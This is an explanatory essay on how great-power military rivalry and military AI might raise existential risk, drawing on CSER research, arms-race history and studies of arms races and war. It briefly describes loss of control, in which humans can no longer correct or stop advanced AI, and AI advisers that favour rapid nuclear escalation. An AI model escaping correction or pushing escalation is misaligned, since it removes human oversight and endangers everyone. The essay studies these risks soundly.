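# Military competition, emerging technology and existential risk

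## What counts as an existential risk, and how military rivalry enters

Existential risk studies is a field of research on events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. War has been part of the subject from the beginning. In 1955, Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned that nuclear weapons could end the human species. Over the past decade, researchers in the field have also begun to study how armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI). They ask whether rivalry between great powers (states with worldwide interests and the armed strength to defend them, such as the United States, China and Russia) makes a global catastrophe more likely. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge is one of the main institutions doing this work.

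The claim is that military rivalry raises existential risk, mostly indirectly, by making states adopt new weapons sooner and test them less. This increases the chance of a war or an accident so large that civilisation might not recover. Judging the claim requires keeping its terms distinct, because a war can be a global catastrophe without being an existential one, and a technology can add to existential risk without being an existential risk itself.

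### Extinction, collapse and catastrophe

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in 2002. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts a risk as existential if it threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, adopt a shorter definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions also cover outcomes that people survive, such as a collapse from which humanity never recovers or a worldwide tyranny that can never be overthrown. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers and rejects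 the simpler definition of existential catastrophe as human extinction.

These outcomes differ from other disasters because nobody gets a second try. Bostrom illustrates this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. His reason was that only the second war would end human history, on a planet that should stay habitable for at least another billion years. Bostrom calculates that a billion people living sustainably on Earth for a billion years would add up to 10^18 years of life, or roughly 10^16 lives of normal length.

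The sum depends on the moral assumptions that a life has the same value whenever someone lives it and that the lives of people who do not yet exist count in full. Many philosophers deny this. In their edited collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) acknowledge that how much worse an existential catastrophe is than a lesser one depends heavily on the weight given to possible future people. A reader who gives them little weight can still care about great-power war, but won't think the step from 99% to 100% matters far more than everything before it.

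Civilisational collapse, which falls between a very bad war and extinction, is the breakdown of states, trade and food supply over most of the world. Humanity may or may not recover from it. Archaeologists and historians use the word "collapse" for smaller events. Roman, in *Theories and Models*, cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established social and political complexity. By that definition, a single kingdom can collapse while its neighbours carry on. Writers on existential risk mean something global and long-lasting. The EA Forum's entry *civilizational collapse* defines it as a drastic fall in population or in political, economic or social complexity, across essentially the entire world and for an extended period. Ord treats collapse as an existential catastrophe only if recovery is impossible.

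That condition is harder to meet than it looks. Bostrom observes that one might expect survivors to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, perhaps following a global thermonuclear war. Anyone who predicts a permanent collapse, he says, must explain why recovery would fail. He argues that an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding would also need a cause strong enough to bring down global civilisation, too weak to kill everybody, and liable to strike again each time people had rebuilt to a certain level.

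### Where to draw the line for a global catastrophe

"Global catastrophic risk" is the looser term. Bostrom and Cirkovic use it for risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They exclude a disaster that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, but include one that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region of the world escapes unharmed. They saw no need for a precise threshold between these figures. Humanity has survived many catastrophes that meet the upper figure, and their examples include both world wars, the Black Death, the Spanish flu and the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China.

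The gap between 10,000 and 10 million deaths is awkward for weapons, because many imaginable attacks fall within it. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, a CSER chapter by Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), therefore sets a working threshold. An event, or a series of directly connected events, must kill at least one million people, within a period of minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. Maas and colleagues admit that any such line is open to challenge.

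The two definitions use different numbers and count different harms. Maas and colleagues count only deaths, while Bostrom and Cirkovic also count financial losses and harm to well-being. Maas and colleagues also require harm in several regions, and some of the older examples would not meet this requirement. The table applies both definitions, and the definition of existential catastrophe, to seven cases.

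| Event | Global catastrophe for Bostrom and Cirkovic? | Global catastrophe for Maas and colleagues? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earthquake that kills 10,000 | No | No | No |
| The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki (at least 214,000 deaths) | Undecided | No | No |
| A war that kills two million across several regions | Undecided | Yes | No |
| The famine of China's Great Leap Forward (over 10 million deaths, one country) | Yes | No | No |
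| A nuclear war that kills billions and brings down most states, after which survivors rebuild | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human extinction within a few years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A permanent worldwide tyranny that kills few people | Yes | No | Yes |

Bostrom and Cirkovic treat existential risks as the most severe subset of global catastrophic risks. The last row shows that defining a global catastrophe by deaths alone would leave some existential risks outside that group.

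Whether some military uses of AI count as global catastrophic risks depends on where the threshold is set. Maas and colleagues, who set it at one million deaths, cite a discussion of whether a small state could use swarms of armed drones to kill as many as 100,000 people. Because such an attack would fall short of their threshold by a factor of ten, they conclude that autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without a human choosing each one) are unlikely to be a global catastrophic risk by themselves in the near term. Someone who set the threshold at 100,000 deaths could reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, while at ten million the attack would fall short by a factor of a hundred. The choice matters little for a full nuclear exchange between great powers, which would pass any of these thresholds. Maas and colleagues see much more potential for catastrophe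 in the combination of AI and nuclear weapons.

### Risks and risk factors

Toby Ord distinguishes existential risks from risk factors in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a podcast interview about his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He calls something an existential risk if it could itself destroy humanity or its potential, as an asteroid or a supervolcano could, and a risk factor if it makes such a disaster more likely. A weapon that could never kill a million people might still be a risk factor. One can test whether great-power war is one by asking how far total existential risk would fall if such a war were certain not to happen in the coming century.

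Written out, the contribution of a factor F is a difference between two probabilities:

contribution of F = P(existential catastrophe) − P(existential catastrophe if F were absent)

Great-power war is Ord's main example of a risk factor, and he guesses that eliminating it would remove about a tenth of total existential risk. His main reasons are that states that did not fear one another would cooperate better on every other danger and build fewer weapons, rather than that fewer people would die in battle. He includes the Cold War as an example, so the factor is the standing threat of war as much as the fighting. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that a war could push the countries in it to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to fund new and more dangerous ones. Their definition of a risk factor also includes things that weaken humanity's ability to respond when a catastrophe threatens.

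Contributions measured in this way do not add up to the total, because factors overlap. For example, a catastrophe might happen only if two great powers are hostile and one of them has put a badly tested system into its missile-warning network. Removing either factor would prevent the catastrophe, so each is credited with the whole risk, and adding the two counts it twice. Adding "great-power war" to "nuclear war" is the same mistake, because Ord means them as two ways of dividing one total.

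Ord also calls the idea of a risk factor dangerous, because nearly everything that makes societies work better or worse affects existential risk to some degree. He suggests that better education, for example, might well lower it. People can therefore always find a way to argue that a cause they already like reduces the risk of extinction, and this diverts effort from narrower problems where it would do more good. The same worry applies here, since it is much easier to show that military AI could be a risk factor than to show that its contribution is large.

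Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI can play this part without coming close to human-level intelligence. If governments believe they are in an AI race, that belief could hinder international cooperation, weaken the incentive to take safety precautions and push them to invest in autonomous weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think the belief alone may have these effects, whoever is actually ahead. They draw on Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's distinction between misuse, where someone deliberately does harm with AI; accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended; and structural risks, where the technology changes the circumstances in which people make decisions. A general faces a structural risk if the other side's faster systems leave less time to think, even if every machine involved works perfectly. Their position paper describes causal routes but does not measure them.

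### The centre in Cambridge

CSER researchers tend to focus on indirect routes to existential catastrophe. Ord remarks in the interview that they think climate change is a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of risk factors and the possible collapse of civilisation. *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter in the same tradition, argues that researchers who look only for single hazards will miss existential outcomes that grow out of social vulnerabilities and interacting processes, many of which look unremarkable on their own.

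The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to build Skype, founded the centre in 2012. It is now one of three research centres in the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. The historian Matthew Connelly became director in July 2023, in a five-year post funded by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki who studies nuclear war, took over in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's profile page, *Sonja Amadae*. A donor has since endowed a permanent chair, the Rees Feinberg professorship of global risk, which Rees describes in Cambridge in America's *An Investment in Civilization* as a step towards making the centre a permanent feature of the university. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns against autonomous weapons,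 with films about "slaughterbots", so a sceptic might wonder about its influence on the centre. The 2023 chapter, however, expresses doubt that the swarms in those films could kill on a global scale any time soon.

Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke wrote the chapter for a CSER volume, *The Era of Global Risk*. Several other people with ties to the centre have worked on military technology or on what might follow its use. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's staff list, *People*, listed Shahar Avin as an assistant research professor at CSER in May 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has written about the idea of an AI race between states, is a former executive director of CSER and, according to his profile there, directs the Cambridge programme AI: Futures and Responsibility. An undated Centre for Science and Policy directory, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*,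 lists Haydn Belfield as academic project manager and Luke Kemp as research associate, though either may have moved on since. In the collection *How Worlds Collapse*, Kemp wrote a chapter on how inequality makes societies fragile, and Belfield wrote one on collapse, recovery and existential risk.

Under Amadae, the centre has made nuclear weapons a priority again. In 2026 it published a free textbook and an open course on them with the University of Helsinki. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, Amadae argues that a new nuclear arms race is starting, and points out that the United States, Russia and China have spent the past decade upgrading their weapons and the systems that control them.

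### What armed forces do with AI

Military AI means any use of AI by armed forces, and most of it is mundane. Maas and colleagues list planning and logistics, sifting data for intelligence analysts, finding and fixing weaknesses in computer networks (or exploiting an enemy's), early warning and missile defence, and vehicles that steer themselves on land, at sea or in the air. One of the best-known successes is DART, a scheduling program that the American military used to plan the movement of supplies during the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said that DART alone had repaid 30 years of investment in AI. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Maas and colleagues quote, expected most military algorithms to be used in areas such as logistics and training rather than on the battlefield.

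Weapons with some autonomy are older than people tend to assume. Some torpedoes in the Second World War steered towards the sound of a ship, and dozens of navies have for years relied on guns that shoot down incoming missiles without a sailor picking each target. A 2017 survey found 49 deployed weapon systems that could engage targets without a human operator, and a 2021 United Nations report suggested that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had attacked retreating soldiers in Libya fully autonomously. The 2020 killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh is harder to classify, because a person more than 1,000 miles away reportedly fired the gun, but AI corrected the aim for a signal delay of over a second and a half. A definition that covered only autonomous weapons would leave out that killing, along with the uses that may matter most for nuclear war, such as software that sorts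 warnings or advises commanders.

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening a response so damaging that attacking would not be worthwhile. Between nuclear powers it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. A government that doubts its second strike has a reason to fire early in a crisis, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to fire earlier still. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first or by rushing to arm. Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, communications, people and procedures for carrying out the threat of retaliation. Satellites and radars look for incoming missiles, officers judge whether an alarm is real, a leader decides whether to launch, and secure links carry the order to the crews. The system must deliver a launch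 order even during an attack, but also prevent any launch without an order, and these requirements conflict. Amadae puts the time for a decision at about 15 minutes, and fears that leaders with so little time might defer to AI systems, some of which tend to favour rapid escalation.

### The argument in four steps

With the terms in place, the argument that links military rivalry to existential risk runs as follows.

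1. Rivalry between great powers makes them adopt new military technology, AI included, sooner and with less testing than they otherwise would.
2. Faster and less tested adoption raises the chance of a great-power war, of a weapon that kills on a mass scale, or of a loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems.
3. The resulting event reaches global scale.
4. Civilisation collapses and never recovers, or humanity dies out.

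Few proponents state the argument this bluntly, and hardly anyone defends every step equally. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen focus mainly on the first two steps. Maas and colleagues address the second and third for AI that exists now or soon will, and outline six ways it could make nuclear escalation more likely. They set aside the more capable systems that most of the literature on AI and extinction is about.

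The probability of the whole chain is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. This product shrinks quickly as steps are added. If each of four steps had an even chance given the ones before it, all four would happen one time in sixteen. Ord makes a related point about stories in which two disasters strike together. If each has a chance of one in a hundred and they are independent, the chance of both is one in ten thousand, so the story needs some link between them before it deserves much worry. The steps here are linked, since each is supposed to help cause the next. But great powers could also blunder into a nuclear war with thoroughly tested equipment, or with no AI at all, so rivalry over military technology adds only the difference between the risk with that rivalry and the risk without it. There is no record of past cases from which to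 calculate this difference. Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledge that for many risks of this type, analysts have to rely on plausibility arguments, analogies and subjective judgement.

The three dangers in the second step also progress differently through the remaining steps. A nuclear war would cause collapse only if it spread and then did lasting damage to the climate, farming and government. Loss of control over a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, might lead to extinction without a collapse first, in which case the third and fourth steps would nearly merge.

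A reader who accepts the first three steps of the argument but doubts the fourth should call military AI a contributor to global catastrophic risk. The CSER chapter's title also refers only to global catastrophic risk. To call military AI a contributor to existential risk, the reader would need either the explanation Bostrom asks for, of why the survivors would never rebuild, or a reason to think no one would survive.

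## Arms races in the past and in military AI

The argument that links military rivalry to existential risk starts from the claim that rivalry makes states adopt new weapons sooner and test them less. People usually call this an arms race, but they use the phrase for almost any competition over weapons. Evaluating the claim requires a narrower definition, because armed forces routinely replace old equipment whether or not a rival threatens them.

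### What turns a build-up into a race

Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies to AI a definition of arms races that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under this definition, two or more states are in an arms race when their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of military competition between them rather than domestic politics. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace took growth of 4 to 5% a year, after inflation, as normal. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%. A budget doubles in about sixteen years at 4.5% annual growth and in about three years at 25%.

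By this test, a state that buys better aircraft at an ordinary pace is only modernising, even if it has one particular enemy in mind. The test is hard to apply. Caughley (2025), in *Racing Towards Risk*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, points out that a count of warheads misses improvements in accuracy and targeting, and that governments are often secretive about what they spend on nuclear weapons. A smaller, more accurate arsenal might frighten a rival more than a large one, and Wallace's measure would not register the change.

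A security dilemma is broader than an arms race. The political scientist Robert Jervis described it in 1978 as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. This can happen even when no state is spending unusually fast. For example, a radar network built over twenty years may still worry a neighbour whose missiles it could help to shoot down. If the neighbour responds and the first state answers in turn, the dilemma can grow into an arms race. But a race can also start without a security dilemma. When a state intends to attack, its rival's fear is accurate, and arming may be the rival's best option. Scharre, citing the political scientist Charles Glaser, points out that making a rival less secure isn't bad in itself, since it may deter aggression. It does harm when the rival's response leaves both sides worse off.

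Some analysts would drop the term "arms race". Costlow, Peters and Balzer (2023), in *A Misleading Metaphor*, rely on three Cold War studies of how American and Soviet arms decisions affected each other. A RAND study finished in 1973 found that responses were slow, occasional and too varied for any general theory to cover. An official history that the Pentagon completed in 1981, using secret records, found that neither side closely imitated the other, and that budgets, organisations and national habits of thought shaped what each one built. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had reached a similar view from public data in 1974. Harold Brown, defence secretary in the late 1970s, said more bluntly that the Soviets built whether the United States built or cut.

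Costlow and his co-authors want the United States to prepare for a larger nuclear arsenal, so they have a reason to play down the danger of provoking a rival. The studies still cast doubt on whether supposed arms races meet Wallace's condition that competition between the rivals must drive the growth. Costlow and his co-authors accept that states react to one another but deny that this is the main influence. If they are right, ending a rivalry would slow the adoption of new weapons, but by less than the word "race" implies.

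### The German bomb

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. Many of the scientists who later joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, believed they were racing Hitler and might be behind.

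The Manhattan Project produced the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but Germany had stopped competing by the time the project was fully under way. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl (2022), in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, date Hitler's decision against a crash programme to June 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists on the German programme thought that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the labour and materials for other weapons.

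Belfield, a CSER researcher, and Ruhl think the scientists were right to push for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. They argue that better intelligence would have weakened the case for the project, delayed nuclear weapons and freed resources worth 0.4% of American GDP in 1944 for other war production. Better intelligence would also have denied the Soviet Union the secrets its spies stole.

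The response to better intelligence, when it did arrive, gives some reason for doubt. In late 1944 an American team following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around that time, when he learned that the Germans had given up, but hardly anyone else did. The United States had started the project out of fear of a German bomb, but kept working on it after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and tested its first bomb in July.

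### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many American officials and experts became convinced that it was also far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads from one continent to another. Some forecast that it would have hundreds of them within a few years. With such a lead, the Soviet Union might blackmail the United States or even destroy its bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in the 1960 presidential election.

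The missile gap was in the United States' favor. Belfield and Ruhl quote the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs in 1961, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. Ellsberg attributes the Soviet count to that year's National Intelligence Estimate. The declassified estimate of September 1961 instead gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, which was still far below earlier forecasts. The American army and navy had doubted the supposed Soviet lead while it was still the official view, but they had not prevailed.

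The scare led the United States to build a large force of land-based missiles. It had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs in place by 1967, and most of that growth came after the 1961 estimate had shown there was no missile gap. Belfield and Ruhl say that the sprint hastened the present situation, in which a president who is warned of incoming missiles must choose a response within minutes. Soviet missiles would probably have created that situation eventually, so the mistake mainly made the danger arrive sooner.

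### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that Soviet specialists took Nixon's announcement as cover for secret work. American intelligence may have helped to mislead them. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, argued that American double agents had fed Moscow false reports of a hidden programme.

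The United States had in fact kept only defensive research. In the early 1970s the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme, which also included the military's own institutes, came to employ tens of thousands of people. It turned several deadly diseases into weapons and built factories to produce them in quantity. In 1979 an accident at a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

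Fear of America was only part of the reason for the Soviet biological weapons programme. In their 2012 history of it, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas also describe ambitious biologists, especially Yuri Ovchinnikov of the Academy of Sciences, who promised military results from the new genetics and won funding for a science that Stalin's government had crippled. This fits the claim by Costlow and his co-authors that the Soviet arms industry often built weapons for its own reasons.

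In each of these three cases, one state rushed to build a weapon that its rival was barely building or had given up. At the time, none of them was an arms race by Wallace's definition, but the nuclear cases later became races. By Caughley's figures, the American stockpile peaked at 31,000 weapons in 1967 and the Soviet stockpile at an estimated 40,000 in 1986. A government that wrongly believes it is in a race can therefore start a real one, because its rival has to respond to the weapons it builds.

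### Mistaken beliefs and bad decisions

Belfield and Ruhl use the two nuclear cases to warn policy makers about new claims of a "race", whether in AI, hypersonic missiles or space. They borrow Glaser's idea of suboptimal arming, in which a state's decision to build up is "poorly matched to its security environment" and a different choice, such as restraint or an offer of arms control, would have left it safer.

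Belfield and Ruhl distinguish false beliefs from suboptimal decisions. They say that some sprints are justified and that some mistaken ones do no harm. The scientists of 1942 were wrong about Germany, but coming second to a Nazi bomb would have been so dangerous that even a small chance of one justified a large effort. The missile gap is a clearer example of suboptimal arming, since sceptics inside the American government had already cast doubt on the forecasts. The Soviet biological programme is clearer still, because even if the United States had been cheating, the Soviet Union already had a large nuclear arsenal to deter a biological attack.

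Mistakes of this kind may be more likely with AI than with missiles, because software is harder to verify from outside than silos, which satellites can photograph. Belfield and Ruhl cite Missy Cummings, an expert on autonomous systems, who warns that a state can easily fake progress in AI and that its rivals may then spend heavily trying to copy abilities nobody has. Khrushchev faked progress in missiles in much the same way. Writing in 2022, Belfield and Ruhl also thought warnings of an "AI gap" with China were overdone, because the United States and its allies led in semiconductors, influential research and talent.

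*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives a more recent example. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares fell sharply. Later analysis suggested that the model's performance was predictable from existing trends. The paper recommends that any government-led AI project devote substantial intelligence resources to assessing China's actual progress, because leaders who wrongly believe they are in a close race may take risks that make a catastrophe more likely.

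Better intelligence is also the main remedy that Belfield and Ruhl propose. It would have helped in all three historical cases, but they also show its limits. The American bomb and missile programmes both continued after accurate information arrived. By then they had budgets, factories and powerful supporters, so the information would have had to arrive before those existed. Intelligence can also underestimate a threat. For more than fifteen years, Western governments badly understated the biological programme of the Soviet Union, a treaty partner, and advice to be sceptical about alarming claims would have made that error worse.

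### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) go further than Belfield and Ruhl, arguing that talk of an AI race is dangerous even when no race exists. Like Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen after them, they expect such talk to discourage safety work and cooperation. It may also bring about the race it describes. A real race would increase the pressure to cut corners on safety and the risk of conflict, and a decisive victory would give the winner great power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh ask researchers to push back against this rhetoric and describe AI in terms of shared priorities instead.

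Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh concede in their abstract that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy", including China's announcement of ambitious goals for AI. The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff accepts much of their case in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), but thinks that an AI race had long since become real in practice. If the rivalry already exists, changing the vocabulary will do less than Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh hope, because officials who fear an enemy's weapons will fear them whatever the rivalry is called. Their argument is strongest where the facts are uncertain and one side can still be talked into a race.

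Since 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh has applied it to the United States and China. The race is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as capable humans. Many American politicians and executives believe the country that builds AGI first will gain a lasting advantage over all others. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh says the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and largely remains one, since a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. In his account, the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American, and the threat of China serves as an argument against regulating them.

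The evidence concerns both China's behaviour and the people who describe an AI race. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, report that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close. The government is mainly interested in spreading existing AI through the economy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, adds that China's national strategy for AI adoption does not mention AGI, that the five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring ways to develop it, and that the state has made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power. The article also reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars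 in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The chief executive of Scale AI, which had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Donald Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

A motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, but the evidence from China is harder to dismiss. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), also do not think a race to AGI is under way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd in a race. They also fear that China could begin to race if the American account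 of a race takes hold. The two papers offer less independent support than they seem to, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worked on both and all three researchers draw on Ó hÉigeartaigh.

Most of this evidence is public, and in 1975 the public evidence would have suggested that the Soviet Union was complying with its treaty. An AGI project would be harder to hide than Biopreparat, though, because it would need huge numbers of advanced chips and the power stations to run them. There is also some evidence on the other side, since the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. But according to the *Transformer* article, Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion when Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. On balance, there is a good case that Beijing was not racing to AGI as of early 2026. This is little evidence about weapons, however, because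 a government that regards AI as a tool for industry can still put it into drones as fast as possible.

### Is military AI an arms race now?

Scharre, a former Pentagon official, answered no in 2021. One of his reasons is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon. Countries that adopt it widely may gain more from higher productivity than from any military use. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, argues that AI companies compete for profit and market share, and that most of the leading ones do not build weapons. It adds that someone who chooses the right statistics can show almost any country winning.

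This is a sound objection to the phrase "AI arms race", but a weak one to the idea of a race in weapons that use AI. The internal combustion engine was also a general-purpose technology, and states still raced to build tanks and bombers that ran on it. Whether there is a race in AI weapons depends on how fast rivals are buying them, so Scharre's other reason, spending, matters more. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI-related research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of a budget of over $700 billion. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he put the share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition" that will be won by the armed force whose culture best absorbs the technology.

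Wallace's test concerns growth, so AI's small share of the budget does not settle whether there is an arms race. The *Transformer* article reports that the Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year before inflation, which is far above Wallace's threshold. The $800 million is less than a sixth of the $5 billion estimate for 2020. Analysts disagree about what counts as AI, so any growth figure depends on using the same definition every year.

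American plans have since become much larger. In its budget request for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the Pentagon gave autonomous systems their own category and asked for $13.4 billion, most of it for uncrewed aircraft. For fiscal 2027 it asked for about $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had a budget of about $225 million the year before. Most of that money depended on Congress passing a separate spending bill. The total defence request also grew, to about $1.5 trillion from roughly $1 trillion the year before. Lawfare reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into a range of systems and described military AI as a race that the faster side wins.

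China publishes no budget for military AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined Chinese procurement records and estimated in 2021 that China's armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is now old, and the official defence budget has grown by about 7% a year since 2022. Chinese doctrine treats "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is used throughout the armed forces, as the next stage of military development. The Communist Party's proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026 call for faster work on uncrewed, intelligent forces and on ways to counter them. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the armed forces displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots.

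| Part of Wallace's test | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of total military spending | About 50% in the 2027 request, before inflation | About 7% a year officially, before inflation |
| Growth of spending on military AI | Far above 10% a year, on any count | Unknown |
| Rivalry as the cause | Partly | Partly |

On these figures, the American plans would meet the test for abnormal growth if Congress funded them, while China's official spending falls between normal growth and a race. Official Chinese figures probably leave out some military spending, but that affects their level more than their growth rate. The growth also has more than one cause. Both countries have watched Ukraine and Russia fight with cheap drones, and might have bought many more drones even without fearing each other. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that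 smaller wars serve as testing grounds and speed up competition between great powers. They say that "arms race dynamics are already observable", and point to the spread of battle-tested systems and to exchanges of military knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

By late 2026, Scharre's argument from low spending had lost most of its force for the United States, and nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether it holds for China. The United States is building up autonomous weapons very quickly, while China is modernising its military at an unknown speed. The evidence still does not show an arms race, though it comes much closer than it did in 2021. Scharre thinks that even without an arms race, a security dilemma is enough to push states into automating their forces, since each fears that a rival's machines will decide faster than its own officers, and to tempt them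 to field AI before they have tested it properly.

### Whether arms races lead to war

An arms race in military AI would matter for existential risk mainly if it made a great-power war more likely or put unsafe systems into service. Political scientists have studied the link between arms races and war statistically since the 1970s, using records of past disputes between states. Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965 and found that almost all of those that followed an arms race ended in war.

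Paul Diehl, another political scientist, repeated the study in 1983 with different rules. Wallace had broken large wars into pairs of states, so the two world wars counted many times. His index of arms races also multiplied the two sides' growth rates, so one state arming alone could look like a race. Diehl merged the pairs and counted a race only if both sides had raised military spending by at least 8% a year over the three years before the dispute. With these changes, most of the effect disappeared.

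| Study | Disputes after an arms race | Of these, ended in war | Other disputes | Of these, ended in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |

Diehl's first group contained only twelve disputes, so one more war or one fewer would move the figure from 25% to 33% or 17%. In the late 1990s, Susan Sample partly revived Wallace's conclusion. She found that disputes were more likely to escalate after both sides had built up their forces, even under stricter rules than Wallace's. The effect weakened or vanished after 1945, and nuclear weapons are one likely explanation.

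All these studies looked only at states already in a dispute, so they could not show whether arms races make disputes more or less common. If a build-up deters a rival from starting a dispute, for example, that case never enters the data. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison addressed this by identifying arms races between rival states from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed, and found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. In 2011 Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl compared rivals with other pairs of states and found that the link between arms races and war was strongest within existing rivalries.

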